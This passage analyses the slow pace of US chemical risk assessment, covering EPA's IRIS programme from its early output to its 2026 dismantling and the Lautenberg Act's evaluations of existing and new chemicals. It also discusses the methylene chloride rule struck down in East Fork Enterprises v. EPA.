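| 2000 | 7.8 | $1.7 million | – | 5 |
| 2001 | 7.8 | $1.9 million | – | 7 |
| 2002 | 7.8 | $6.7 million | – | 3 |
| 2003 | 12.8 | $2.3 million | – | 11 |
| 2004 | 27 | $6.9 million | 1 | 4 |
| 2005 | 37 | $8.2 million | 5 | 4 |
| 2006 | 37 | $8.4 million | 16 | 2 |
| 2007 | 37 | $9.6 million | 16 | 2 |

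From 2000 to 2002 the programme completed one assessment for every 1.6 years of staff time, and from 2005 to 2007 one for every 14 years. The comparison exaggerates the decline in productivity. In earlier years, chemical managers in other EPA offices led assessments voluntarily, and the programme's staff count probably leaves out much of their time. Many drafts from the later years were also still under review. Even so, the programme added staff without finishing more assessments.

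Most of the assessments in the database date from the programme's early years. EPA completed no more than 11 in any of the ten years before GAO's 2008 report, or 110 at most, so at least 430 of the 540 must be older. That implies about 35 a year early on. In those years EPA's regulatory offices wrote summaries and agency workgroups approved them. EPA did not add outside peer review and a longer supporting document for each chemical until the mid-1990s, so the assessments completed at the faster early pace had less outside scrutiny.

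Between 2001 and 2003, EPA searched the literature on 460 chemicals in IRIS and found that 287 might need updating. For 169 of them, new information could change an existing estimate. At five assessments a year, updating all 287 would have taken 57 years, even if EPA assessed no new chemicals.

The number of assessments users needed is uncertain. In 2003 EPA estimated 50 a year, but in 2013 GAO found too little support for this figure. IRIS officials then suggested that the need might be in the hundreds, without explaining how they arrived at that. The number of requests was not a reliable measure either, because some EPA offices had stopped nominating new chemicals in the expectation of long delays. They preferred to repeat their support for assessments already under way.

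Output rose briefly after the 2009 reform. EPA completed 16 assessments in the first year and a half, but GAO attributed most of the increase to drafts left over from the old procedure and to chemicals that were easier to assess. In fiscal year 2011 the programme completed four assessments against a goal of 20. It carried 13 of the unfinished ones over into its 2012 goal of 40, but again completed four.

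### Where the time went

OMB began its reviews in 2004, after disputes between EPA and other agencies over several chemicals. From 2005 it required EPA to submit every draft. EPA needed OMB's agreement before it could send a draft to outside experts, and again before it could publish. OMB set no deadlines and usually gave its requirements orally. Of the 16 assessments that had been through the first OMB review by December 2007, 12 had spent six months or more there. EPA's performance target changed from assessments completed to drafts sent to OMB, because EPA no longer controlled the completion dates.

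EPA's attempt to assess naphthalene shows how this worked. Naphthalene is an ingredient of jet fuel and contaminates many military bases. EPA began to reassess the chemical's cancer risk in 2002, and two years later had a draft that would have changed its label from "possible" to "likely" human carcinogen. The Department of Defense, which faced potentially large clean-up costs, and OMB both suggested that EPA suspend the assessment until further research had reduced the uncertainties. EPA went ahead with outside peer review in September 2004. OMB still objected and had EPA convene a second panel to consider tests that OMB thought could be done quickly. In April 2005 the panel concluded that they could not. EPA more or less restarted the assessment, then suspended it in late 2018.

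OMB also directed EPA to abandon five assessments of short-term exposure, the first of their kind, without giving a reason. OMB kept the agencies' comments secret as internal government deliberations. It defended the reviews as a way to improve quality, and EPA officials agreed that some of the comments were valuable. Outsiders could not judge whether the reviews improved quality because they could not see which changes came from scientists and which came from agencies that might have to pay for a clean-up.

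Other delays arose inside EPA. Managers put some assessments on hold to wait for new studies. They also required an uncertainty analysis in every assessment before the agency had guidance on how to write one, which delayed the assessment of the solvent tetrachloroethylene by nearly two years. EPA announced an assessment of chloroform in January 1998, but its chemical manager retired in late 2004 and the post stayed empty until early 2007. EPA took more than four years to conclude that there were too few data to estimate the risks of iso-octane, a component of petrol. GAO thought that this should have taken less than a year. EPA's office for underground fuel tanks asked for an assessment again in 2011, but nobody had done the missing studies.

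### Starting again

Long assessments also create extra work. While an assessment is stalled, scientists publish new studies, so staff have to repeat the literature search and analyse whatever is relevant. EPA may also have adopted new guidelines that the old draft does not follow. The revised draft then has to go through its reviews again, often under a new chemical manager. The assessment of nitrobenzene, which began in 1998, had at least four chemical managers. GAO called this a "domino effect" and warned that in some cases the process essentially had to start over.

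A simple model shows how quickly the time can grow. Suppose that an assessment needs n years of uninterrupted work, that the probability of getting through any one year without a study that forces a restart is q, and that a restart wipes out all previous progress. The expected time to finish is then

(1/q^n − 1) / (1 − q)

If q is 0.8, an assessment that needs two years of work takes 2.8 years on average, but one that needs six years takes about 14. Real restarts usually preserve some earlier work, so the model overstates the effect. It does explain why adding another review can delay an assessment by much longer than the review itself takes.

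The earlier staleness formula assumed that a product changes while its assessment is under way. A chemical's assessment can also go stale, because the evidence changes even though the chemical doesn't. GAO proposed returning to the practice of the 1990s, when EPA generally used only the studies available at the time, with exceptions for unusually important research. An assessment done this way may be out of date when it appears. For most chemicals that still seems better than waiting, which often leaves a much older assessment in place or none at all. EPA acknowledged that waiting for new data could do substantial harm to health.

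GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2020) lists 15 assessments in development in August 2020, 13 of them in the first of seven steps, although EPA told GAO that one of the 13 had reached the third. EPA had completed no assessments since December 2018, and most of those in development had fallen further behind. The projections below were typical.

| Chemical | Next milestone | Date projected in December 2018 | Date projected in June 2020 |
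|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium VI | Outside peer review | Third quarter, fiscal 2020 | First quarter, fiscal 2022 |
| Inorganic arsenic | Draft for public comment | Second quarter, fiscal 2020 | Second quarter, fiscal 2022 |
| PCBs (effects other than cancer) | Draft for public comment | First quarter, fiscal 2021 | Second quarter, fiscal 2024 |

In those 18 months, the date for chromium VI moved back by 18 months, for arsenic by two years and for PCBs by more than three. EPA had begun the arsenic assessment in 2003 and was still asking for public comments on the modelling files behind the draft in December 2023. The chloroform assessment was back at the first step 22 years after EPA had announced it, and GAO could not find out why.

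The number of assessments under way fell from 70 in December 2007 to 55 in September 2011. GAO reports that EPA cut the number from 22 to 13 in December 2018, partly by suspending or discontinuing work.

### Formaldehyde

EPA's reassessment of formaldehyde, a gas that escapes from some building materials and glues, ran into most of these problems. By December 2007 it had been under way for 11 years. Members of Congress and congressional committees had pressed EPA to wait for an update of a major study of exposed people, even though a version of that study had only just appeared. EPA postponed the assessment for years as a result.

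EPA eventually produced a draft of its formaldehyde assessment, and the National Academies reviewed it in 2011. The reviewers found problems with its presentation and methods that they thought applied to IRIS assessments in general. They wanted EPA to use a standard approach to judge the strengths and weaknesses of studies and to weigh the evidence as a whole. EPA said it would change how it wrote its drafts. In late 2018 it suspended the formaldehyde assessment and six others, and gave only a limited explanation.

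EPA completed its formaldehyde assessment in 2024, about 28 years after starting it. The assessment included a reference concentration for illnesses other than cancer and an estimate of cancer potency. EPA used these values in its separate TSCA risk evaluation of formaldehyde. On 3 December 2025, under a new administration, the agency proposed to stop using them in that evaluation.

Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* reports that the agency cited concerns from two federal advisory committees that the IRIS values did not meet TSCA's requirements to use the best available science and to weigh the evidence as a whole. EPA instead proposed to base its estimate for short-term inhalation on sensory irritation, the stinging of eyes, nose and throat. In a press release quoted by the National Law Review, EPA said that the previous administration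 had directed the agency's chemical offices to rely on the IRIS values while the programme was still developing them.

The choice matters because the two approaches treat low doses differently. A cancer potency estimate assigns some added risk to any exposure, while people feel irritation only above a threshold. The same kind of disagreement led to national dioxin limits that differed by a factor of about 100, and 28 years of review had not settled it for formaldehyde. An assessment of such an old chemical should have stayed useful for decades, but EPA moved to set this one aside about a year after publishing it. Public comments on the proposal closed on 2 February 2026, after which EPA was to decide whether to revise the risk evaluation.

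### Why the programme was slow

Industry and the National Academies criticised the quality of the assessments. A chemical industry association representative told Congress in 2000 that outdated and inconsistent information in IRIS made risk assessments less accurate. The Academies' criticism in 2011 carried more weight, because the reviewers had no obvious stake in the result and GAO confirmed that many of the issues had recurred for years. EPA responded by adopting systematic review, in which staff publish a plan and a protocol before they collect and appraise the studies. According to ProPublica, the Academies later found "significant progress". These changes made the work more transparent, but they added public documents to the drafting step, where most assessments were stuck in 2020.

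Others blamed politics. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Politics Infiltrates EPA Chemical Database* criticises reviews that let other agencies influence IRIS listings or demand unreasonable certainty. The Center for Progressive Reform's *GAO Releases New Report on IRIS* reports that GAO praised EPA's later decision to publish the agencies' comments. The naphthalene dispute and the five cancelled assessments support the political explanation. The 2009 reform tested it fairly directly by letting EPA decide again when to send drafts to peer review and when to publish them. OMB's control had slowed the programme, but after the reform output recovered for only about 18 months before falling to four assessments a year.

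The other common explanation is a shortage of staff. In 2007 IRIS received about 0.1 per cent of EPA's budget, and according to an analysis that EPA gave GAO in April 2024, the division responsible for IRIS lacked the resources to meet demand. But the programme had nearly five times as many staff in 2007 as in 2000 and finished fewer assessments. More scientists could have written more drafts, but most of the delay in those years came from reviews, suspensions and repeated work. Staffing probably mattered more once fewer reviews were outside EPA's control.

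These explanations are more compatible than their supporters tended to admit. Criticism of the methods led to more review, which gave opponents more chances to cause delay. The delays then made the assessments easier to criticise as out of date. Companies and agencies that faced large clean-up bills had little reason to want a faster process.

### The end of the programme

The National Association of Manufacturers complained to EPA's administrator in April 2025 that IRIS increasingly led to "overly burdensome regulations". That year congressional Republicans introduced the No IRIS Act, which would have barred EPA from using IRIS assessments in rules, permits and enforcement. Congress never voted on it. Meanwhile, EPA reassigned most of the programme's dozens of scientists, ProPublica reported. IRIS left the Office of Research and Development in February 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental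 and Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026). EPA had also withheld an assessment of PFNA, a forever chemical, that IRIS staff completed in April 2025.

On 27 April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, made the change explicit in a memorandum to the agency's offices, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). He transferred hazard and dose-response assessment to the offices that write regulations, told them to review past decisions that relied on IRIS, and encouraged outside users to do the same. The existing assessments would stay online, with a notice that their values were not necessarily intended as regulatory levels.

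One of Fotouhi's reasons was that Congress had never authorised IRIS. He also argued that hazard assessments involve policy judgments, such as which uncertainty factors to apply and which population to protect, and that these should follow the law each office works under. He said offices had lost time reconciling IRIS values with their own legal duties and that this had sometimes delayed new standards, but he named no examples.

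The Red Book supports part of this argument, since its committee found dozens of points at which assessors must choose between plausible options. The choice of which population to protect may well depend on the law. But Fotouhi also listed the shape of the dose-response curve, and the way a chemical causes cancer does not depend on the statute. If two EPA offices used different curves for the same chemical and effect, at least one would probably be wrong.

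Fotouhi also argued that IRIS scientists piled one cautious assumption on another. His main example was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, which IRIS concluded in 2016 was a more potent carcinogen than previously thought. He wrote that critics had found the IRIS value to be at least 10,000 times below natural levels in the human body. He also cited a March 2026 proposal in which EPA attributed a difference of up to five times to two choices, the dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit. Those choices cannot account for most of the gap, because correcting both would still leave the value some 2,000 times below natural levels. The gap also does not prove the value wrong, because a cancer value estimates the added risk from outside exposure, and the ethylene oxide that the body makes could itself cause some of the cancers that occur anyway. The critics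 are right that such a small added risk would be very hard to detect in a study of people.

Opponents of the memorandum worried about who would now make these judgments. EPA had deliberately kept IRIS apart from the offices that write rules, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* objects to the loss of this separation between science and policy. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that anyone who wanted to ignore a permit based on an IRIS number could now cite the memorandum to challenge that number. ProPublica also noted that Fotouhi, while in private practice as a lawyer, had represented Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. EPA's press office replied that he had complied with all ethics obligations, that nobody could ignore existing rules, and that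 changing them would require public participation.

The change may speed up some decisions. GAO reported in 2013 that EPA's Office of Water wrote its own assessments of less controversial chemicals to meet legal deadlines and asked IRIS to do the difficult ones. The regulatory offices now have to do the difficult ones too. The instruction to review past decisions adds to their work, because every finished assessment that an office no longer trusts goes back into the backlog.

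The American Council on Science and Health's *Adios, IRIS* describes the new arrangement as a return to how EPA worked before IRIS. EPA had created IRIS to make its offices consistent, and Targ and colleagues expect that the offices may now diverge again, although a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions is supposed to coordinate them. States had already begun to set their own toxicity values while they waited for IRIS, and these often differed. In June 2026 Targ and colleagues warned companies that it was unclear which values would govern clean-ups and permits still under negotiation. They suggested that a company operating in several states might follow the strictest standard, while others might challenge standards based on IRIS in court.

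## The 2016 Lautenberg Act and the review of existing chemicals

Unlike IRIS assessments, TSCA risk evaluations have had a legal mandate and deadlines since June 2016, when Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The act required EPA to choose existing chemicals for evaluation, finish each evaluation within a fixed time and restrict any chemical that presented an unreasonable risk. By June 2026 EPA had evaluated 22 chemicals and issued rules on five of them. In September a federal court struck down one of those rules.

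### What Congress changed

Amended section 4 lets EPA order tests whenever it needs new information for a risk evaluation. EPA must explain why it needs the data, but it no longer has to make a finding of risk or exposure, and an order doesn't require a full rulemaking.

This ended the Catch-22 that Denison had complained about, but experiments take as long as before. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that EPA has issued no test orders since October 2024. The firm expects none until companies submit their existing studies on the five chemicals EPA selected in December 2024. EPA has postponed the deadline for those studies to May 2027. The evaluations are due in December 2027, so any new tests would have to fit into about seven months, or 13 if EPA extends the evaluation deadline.

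The Act also created a formal prioritisation step, which takes nine to twelve months. EPA labels a chemical high-priority if it may present an unreasonable risk, and must then begin an evaluation. It can label a chemical low-priority only if it has enough information to justify that label. If the information is still missing at the end of the process, the chemical becomes high-priority, so at this one step a lack of data counts against it. Congress also required at least 20 low-priority designations, and EPA made 20 in February 2020. These gave the public a short official list of chemicals that did not need further study, a list that GAO had found missing in 1990.

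The amendments also barred EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If EPA finds such a risk, it must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove it, a phrase the Second Circuit Court of Appeals quoted in *Labor Council v. EPA*. EPA does consider costs and the availability of alternatives when it chooses the restriction. Congress deleted the phrase "least burdensome", which had been decisive in the 1991 asbestos ruling.

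The act gave EPA six months to start evaluating ten chemicals and required it to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way by December 2019. EPA must finish each evaluation within three years, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year and issue the final rule within two. It can extend these deadlines too, but the extensions for one chemical may not total more than two years. A chemical should therefore go from selection to final rule within five years, or seven at most with extensions.

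With 20 evaluations always under way and each taking three and a half years, EPA would finish about six a year. Congress evidently doubted EPA's capacity, because the Act required the agency to report how many evaluations and rules it could manage and what resources it would need.

### The first ten and the next twenty

EPA chose its first ten chemicals on 19 December 2016, according to a brief that several states filed in later litigation (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2025). It released the first evaluation, of the solvent methylene chloride, on the extended deadline of 19 June 2020. Denison (2020) complained in *Illegal, unscientific, and un-health protective* that EPA had rushed it. EPA released the other nine between August 2020 and January 2021.

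In December 2019 EPA designated another 20 chemicals as high-priority, the minimum required. With the extension, their evaluations were due in June 2023, but EPA missed that deadline for all 20.

The table shows the status as of mid-2026 and any later events. Planned dates come from EPA's July 2026 regulatory agenda, as reported by Beveridge & Diamond and the National Law Review's *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (2026).

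| Chemical | Evaluation due | Evaluation finished | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylene chloride | June 2020 | June 2020 | Rule issued May 2024; court struck it down September 2026 |
| 1-Bromopropane | June 2020 | August 2020 | Rule proposed August 2024; final rule planned for August 2026 |
| HBCD (a group of flame retardants) | June 2020 | September 2020 | Proposal planned for September 2026 |
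| Carbon tetrachloride | June 2020 | November 2020 | Rule issued December 2024; EPA plans to amend it |
| Trichloroethylene | June 2020 | November 2020 | Rule issued December 2024; challenge in the Third Circuit |
| Perchloroethylene | June 2020 | December 2020 | Rule issued December 2024; EPA plans to amend it |
| N-methylpyrrolidone | June 2020 | December 2020 | Rule proposed June 2024; final rule planned for July 2026 |
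| 1,4-Dioxane | June 2020 | December 2020, supplement November 2024 | EPA reconsidering the science; no date for a proposal |
| Asbestos | June 2020 | Chrysotile December 2020, older uses December 2024 | Chrysotile rule issued March 2024, under challenge; proposal on older uses promised by June 2027 |
| Pigment Violet 29 | June 2020 | January 2021 | Rule proposed January 2025; final rule planned for July 2026 |
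| TCEP (a flame retardant) | June 2023 | September 2024 | Proposal planned for December 2026 |
| Formaldehyde | June 2023 | December 2024 | EPA revising its calculations; proposal planned for August 2026 |
| 1,1-Dichloroethane | June 2023 | June 2025 | Proposal overdue since June 2026 |
| 1,3-Butadiene | June 2023 | December 2025 | Proposal due December 2026 |
| Five phthalates (plastic softeners) | June 2023 | December 2025 | Proposals due December 2026 |
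| 1,2-Dichloroethane | June 2023 | May 2026 | Proposal due May 2027 |
| HHCB, phthalic anhydride, TBBPA | June 2023, now 31 December 2026 | Unfinished | Drafts published April to June 2026 |
| trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene, 1,2-dichloropropane | June 2023, now 31 December 2026 | Unfinished | Drafts published August and September 2026 |
| o- and p-Dichlorobenzene, ethylene dibromide, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, triphenyl phosphate | June 2023, now 31 December 2026 | Unfinished | No full drafts by the end of June 2026 |

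EPA did the other two finished evaluations, of the plastic softeners DIDP and DINP, at manufacturers' request. It planned to propose rules on the two chemicals in July and November 2026.

The first ten evaluations took an average of 3.9 years. The ten that EPA has finished from the next group took an average of 5.8 years, and that group's average will rise because the remaining evaluations have already been under way for nearly seven years.

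The early evaluations covered less, which explains part of the difference. The Environmental Defense Fund objected that the 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride ignored the general population on the assumption that other laws addressed those exposures, although companies released more than 4 million pounds of the chemical to air, water and land every year. EPA later supplemented its evaluation of 1,4-dioxane and wrote a second one for asbestos, so evaluating each of these chemicals took about eight years.

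EPA's later evaluations of five phthalates also leave out exposure from food packaging, cosmetics and medical devices, which fall under other agencies, according to Mondaq's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation For Five Phthalates*. EPA found unreasonable risks to workers from all five phthalates, including from ten conditions of use for DEHP. It found no unreasonable risk to the general population from the consumer uses it examined.

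### The court-ordered deadline and the states

The Act sets no penalty for missing its deadlines, so outsiders have to enforce them. In 2023 the Community In-Power and Development Association sued EPA over late evaluations, and a 2024 consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, set new dates. EPA has to finish eleven evaluations in 2026. It announced the first, of 1,2-dichloroethane, on 5 May. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that EPA found an unreasonable risk in 15 conditions of use, all from exposure at work. The other ten evaluations are due by 31 December.

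EPA was still working on the risk evaluations late in the year. It took comments on its drafts for trans-1,2-dichloroethylene until 26 October and 1,2-dichloropropane until 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* (2026). On 13 November it announced another 30 days for comments on HHCB, a synthetic musk in detergents and air fresheners, because a database fault had hidden 24 industry studies from the public. The National Law Review (2026) adds that EPA had already considered these studies in its draft. The extra comment period leaves EPA little more than two weeks to finish the HHCB evaluation on time. The agency has asked the court for extensions on individual chemicals before, and Beveridge & Diamond thought it might do so again.

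Missed deadlines also affect what states can regulate. Once EPA publishes the scope of an evaluation, states generally can't adopt new restrictions on the uses it covers until EPA publishes the evaluation or misses its deadline. States can then act until EPA issues a final rule or finds no unreasonable risk, either of which pre-empts most state restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported in May that a missed deadline had opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation. Few states had written TSCA-like rules for those chemicals, so the immediate effect was small.

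Manufacturers that sell nationally have some reason to want EPA to hurry, since one federal rule is easier to follow than several state ones. But when an evaluation finds a risk, federal preemption of state rules resumes only once EPA issues its final rule, which has taken more than three years after the evaluation even in the quickest cases. A company that expects an unfavourable finding may well prefer delay.

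### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride has gone further through the reformed process than any other chemical. It is a solvent used to strip paint and clean metal, among other things. It can cause cancer, and breathing enough of it can kill immediately. In 2019 EPA banned it in paint removers for consumers. In 2021 the Second Circuit rejected challenges to that rule and held that it was too early to review EPA's decision to leave out commercial uses.

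EPA's 2020 evaluation assessed each condition of use separately. According to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, it covered 53 and found an unreasonable risk to health for 47 of them and none for the other six. EPA assumed that workers wore suitable respirators and gloves where necessary, which the Environmental Defense Fund said grossly understated the danger to them. The fund also objected that EPA treated a worker's added cancer risk as unreasonable only above 1 in 10,000, a threshold it considered a hundred times too high.

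The Biden administration reconsidered EPA's findings on methylene chloride. In July 2021 the Ninth Circuit let EPA take the evaluation back without cancelling it, mainly to review the six findings of no unreasonable risk, as EPA (2022) explains. In November 2022 EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Revision to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Risk Determination* replaced all 53 findings with a single finding that methylene chloride presented an unreasonable risk "as a whole chemical". EPA also stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment. It wrote both changes into its general procedures for risk evaluation in a 2024 rule that replaced the 2017 one.

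The final rule on methylene chloride, issued in May 2024, prohibited 40 of the 53 conditions of use and allowed the other 13 only under strict controls (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). It limited workers' exposure to 2 parts per million averaged over eight hours and 16 parts per million over 15 minutes. The corresponding limits set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) were 25 and 125 parts per million.

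### *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*

Paint companies and the chemical industry's trade association challenged the rule as too strict, and the environmental group Sierra Club challenged it as too weak. By the time the Fifth Circuit heard the case in June 2025, the administration had changed again. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) reports that the judges questioned policies EPA had chosen not to defend. On 15 September 2026 a unanimous panel struck down both the rule and the 2022 risk finding and rejected the Sierra Club's petition.

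The court held that EPA had no authority to find a chemical risky as a whole because the statute clearly requires a separate finding for each condition of use. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* reports that the judges also faulted EPA for abandoning its 2017 approach with little explanation beyond a new reading of the Act.

The court held that EPA has to take protective equipment into account because it is "plainly a critical 'condition' or 'circumstance'" of use, as lawyers at Arnold & Porter quote the ruling on Mondaq. The holding also rests partly on the evidence, since EPA had assumed that workers did not use the equipment properly, while industry commenters had submitted evidence that they did. The ruling therefore doesn't allow EPA to assume that every worker wears a respirator. EPA could still report that respirators are rare in a particular trade if it had evidence for it.

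The court then held that "unreasonable risk" is "a prudential baseline set by the statute", not a factual finding on which judges should defer to experts. It relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The court said TSCA must leave room for some risk and does not authorise a precautionary principle, meaning a rule that would restrict a product on the mere possibility of serious harm.

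The Red Book committee had treated such judgments as policy too, and the Fifth Circuit has now claimed final authority to decide whether EPA's are lawful. But the ruling does not give EPA a numerical target. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect the question to depend on the facts of each case, which makes it hard to know in advance how cautious an evaluation is allowed to be.

EPA also failed the substantial-evidence test on both exposure limits. Its 15-minute limit relied on a single study of twelve people and on an early sign of harm rather than harm itself. Its eight-hour limit relied on a study of rats, and EPA had set aside three studies of exposed people that seemed to contradict it on liver damage. The court accepted that these studies might have flaws but called it "irrational for EPA to ignore evidence contrary to its presuppositions". The court also thought EPA's safety margins were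 unrealistic.

The complaint about the three human studies is the most persuasive of these. An agency can give weak studies little weight, but it has to explain why. The objection to early signs of harm is less convincing, because toxicologists commonly set limits at the first warning sign to prevent injury. Bergeson's firm suggests in the National Law Review that companies might now argue that such signs can never support a finding of unreasonable risk, which would threaten many other evaluations. The court's comparison with OSHA's limits is also weak, because OSHA may require only what industry can achieve, while a TSCA risk finding must ignore cost.

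The court also said, though it did not need to, that the rule itself went too far. EPA may restrict a chemical only "to the extent necessary", and the judges did not accept its argument that it had to ban most uses because companies might be unable to meet the new limits. They said EPA should have looked harder at alternatives to a ban. The court did not restore the "least burdensome" test, so EPA still does not have to work through every milder option in order. In practice the difference may be small, because a careful agency will now want to show why each milder measure would fail.

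The Sierra Club had argued that EPA should have fully evaluated the risks to people living next to plants that use the solvent. Although the court demanded more evidence for restrictions, it accepted EPA's quicker screening study of these risks, partly because the Act gives the agency so little time.

Four months earlier, in *Yurok Tribe v. EPA*, the Ninth Circuit had reviewed a 2024 rule on the flame retardant decaBDE, issued under a separate provision for chemicals that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things. The court held that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to regulate decaBDE in sewage sludge, recycled articles, waste disposal and wastewater. Together, the two rulings mean that EPA needs a detailed record both when it restricts a use and when it decides not to.

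*East Fork* is binding only in the Fifth Circuit, where challenges to the perchloroethylene and chrysotile asbestos rules are also pending. Companies challenging the trichloroethylene rule have already cited it to the Third Circuit. The parties had until 30 October to request a rehearing and until 14 December to petition the Supreme Court. In the meantime, none of the 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride applies, almost ten years after EPA began evaluating the chemical.

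### Deciding use by use

EPA proposed changes to its procedures a year before the ruling and sent the final version to OMB on 4 November 2026. Like the 2017 procedures, the rule would require a finding for each condition of use. It would also specify how EPA should consider protective equipment, confirm the agency's discretion over which uses and routes of exposure to examine, and change the procedure for revising finished evaluations. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reported on 23 November that the rule was still under review, which can take 90 days. Until the rule takes effect, the 2024 procedures remain in the regulations, although they conflict with *East Fork*.

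Supporters of the change expect it to make evaluations more workable because EPA could choose which uses to study and spend its time on those that seem most dangerous. A finding of no unreasonable risk also settles the matter for a harmless use, whereas a whole-chemical finding casts doubt on every use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA* argued that the whole-chemical approach overstated risk.

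The opposite view is that the work per chemical will grow. A chemical like methylene chloride needs 53 findings instead of one, each with its own evidence on exposure and protective equipment, and companies can contest any of them. Bergeson's firm advises its readers to submit more data and submit it earlier. EPA must then read all of it and explain any decision to discount it.

If each of 53 separate findings had a 98 per cent chance of surviving in court, independently of the others, the chance that all of them survived would be 0.98^53, or about 34 per cent, but on average only about one would fail. By this measure, separate findings are safer for EPA than a single one that covers everything. The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because EPA uses the same toxicity figures for every use of a chemical. In *East Fork* the court rejected those figures, so separate findings would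 probably have failed together.

EPA's analysts were already calculating exposure for each use under the whole-chemical approach. The August 2026 draft on trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, for example, listed 19 conditions of use that contributed to the risk to workers. So the additional findings should not require much more science. The additional work is more likely to come from evidence on protective equipment, replies to contrary studies and the revision of old evaluations. How much EPA can save depends on how many uses it leaves out, and those uses remain unassessed even though the chemical counts as finished.

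### Ten years of deadlines

For decades before the Lautenberg Act, EPA restricted almost no existing chemicals. In the ten years after it, the agency evaluated 22 and issued rules on five, all in 2024. Congress gave EPA new powers as well as deadlines, so the deadlines don't explain all of the increase. They clearly had some effect, since EPA published its first evaluation on the last permitted day and is now working to dates in a court order that nobody could have obtained under the old Act.

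Despite the deadlines, EPA worked more slowly than Congress intended. It completed an average of 2.2 evaluations a year over the decade, while the Act implies about six. Even at six a year, evaluating the chemicals in active use would take about 7,000 years, so it matters a lot which ones EPA picks. It sensibly included asbestos and several widely used solvents among its first choices.

EPA has found it harder to make its decisions last. Methylene chloride had a use-by-use finding in 2020, a whole-chemical finding in 2022, and neither a valid finding nor a rule by late 2026. Most of the evidence about the solvent stayed the same during that time, but the administration changed twice, and so did EPA's interpretation of the Act. The four remaining rules from the first ten chemicals are all being challenged in court, and EPA wants to amend at least two of them. In June 2026 the agency was also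 overdue in proposing rules for several chemicals that it had found to present an unreasonable risk, including HBCD, whose evaluation it had finished almost six years earlier. Companies may keep selling these chemicals in the meantime, as they could before 2016.

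## Review of new chemicals before sale since 2016

The Lautenberg Act reversed the default rule for new chemicals but left it in place for existing ones. Since June 2016, no one may make or import a new chemical commercially until EPA has made a finding about its risk, apart from certain exempt chemicals. EPA usually takes far longer than the 90 days Congress allowed, which has created a second backlog, made up of new chemicals that companies want to sell but can't.

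### What happens when EPA does nothing

Under the 1976 Act, a company could start production 90 days after it filed a premanufacture notice unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made formal findings on only about 20 per cent of the notices it received before the reform. It "dropped" the others from further review and let the chemicals go to market.

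EPA must now make a finding on every notice, and the Act lists five. EPA has to issue an order controlling the chemical if it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, or that there is too little information to judge. It must also issue an order if it finds that companies will make the chemical in substantial quantities and that substantial amounts may reach people or the environment. The company can start without an order only if EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". A lack of data, which used to work in the company's favour, now leads to an order.

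EPA describes the change as a fivefold increase in its workload. Its formal findings did increase that much, but the scientific work probably grew less, because EPA already had to look at a chemical before dropping it. Companies also file fewer notices. EPA received 450 full notices in fiscal year 2017 and 192 in fiscal year 2024, counting premanufacture notices (PMNs) and notices for microorganisms and significant new uses of chemicals.

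The 90-day limit is also flexible. EPA can extend it by up to 90 days, but it must publish its reasons, which companies can challenge in court. It has used this power only once since 2016, during the government shutdown of early 2019. Normally it asks the company to suspend the clock voluntarily. Most companies have good reason to agree, because if they refused, EPA would have to decide on an incomplete file, and a finding of insufficient information leads to an order.

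### From notice to decision

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) divides the review into 13 steps. Staff first confirm they received the notice and check, within one to three days, that it identifies the chemical, describes how the company will make it, and estimates releases and worker exposure at each site. The 90-day review period starts only when the notice is complete. Chemists then check that the substance isn't already on the Inventory and write an initial report.

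Several groups of scientists then work partly in parallel. Some estimate how long the chemical will last in the environment and whether it will build up in living things or reach groundwater. Others assess the danger to aquatic life and to people, and these groups all meet to compare results. Engineers estimate releases and workplace exposure from the company's figures, from models or from generic scenarios. Another team estimates how much will reach consumers, the public and the environment. The assessors combine this work into a risk assessment. A case manager discusses it with the company and proposes controls, which EPA managers consider at an "options meeting" before the agency clears the chemical or issues an order. EPA has 90 days to complete all four of the Red Book's steps and decide how to manage the risks, whereas it has three years to evaluate an existing chemical.

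EPA can attempt this only because it reviews new chemicals without most of the data it would want for an existing one. The Act requires a company to submit what it knows or can reasonably find out, but EPA officials told GAO that it does not require any specific tests before filing. Assessors fill the gaps with models and with analogues, which are tested chemicals of similar structure.

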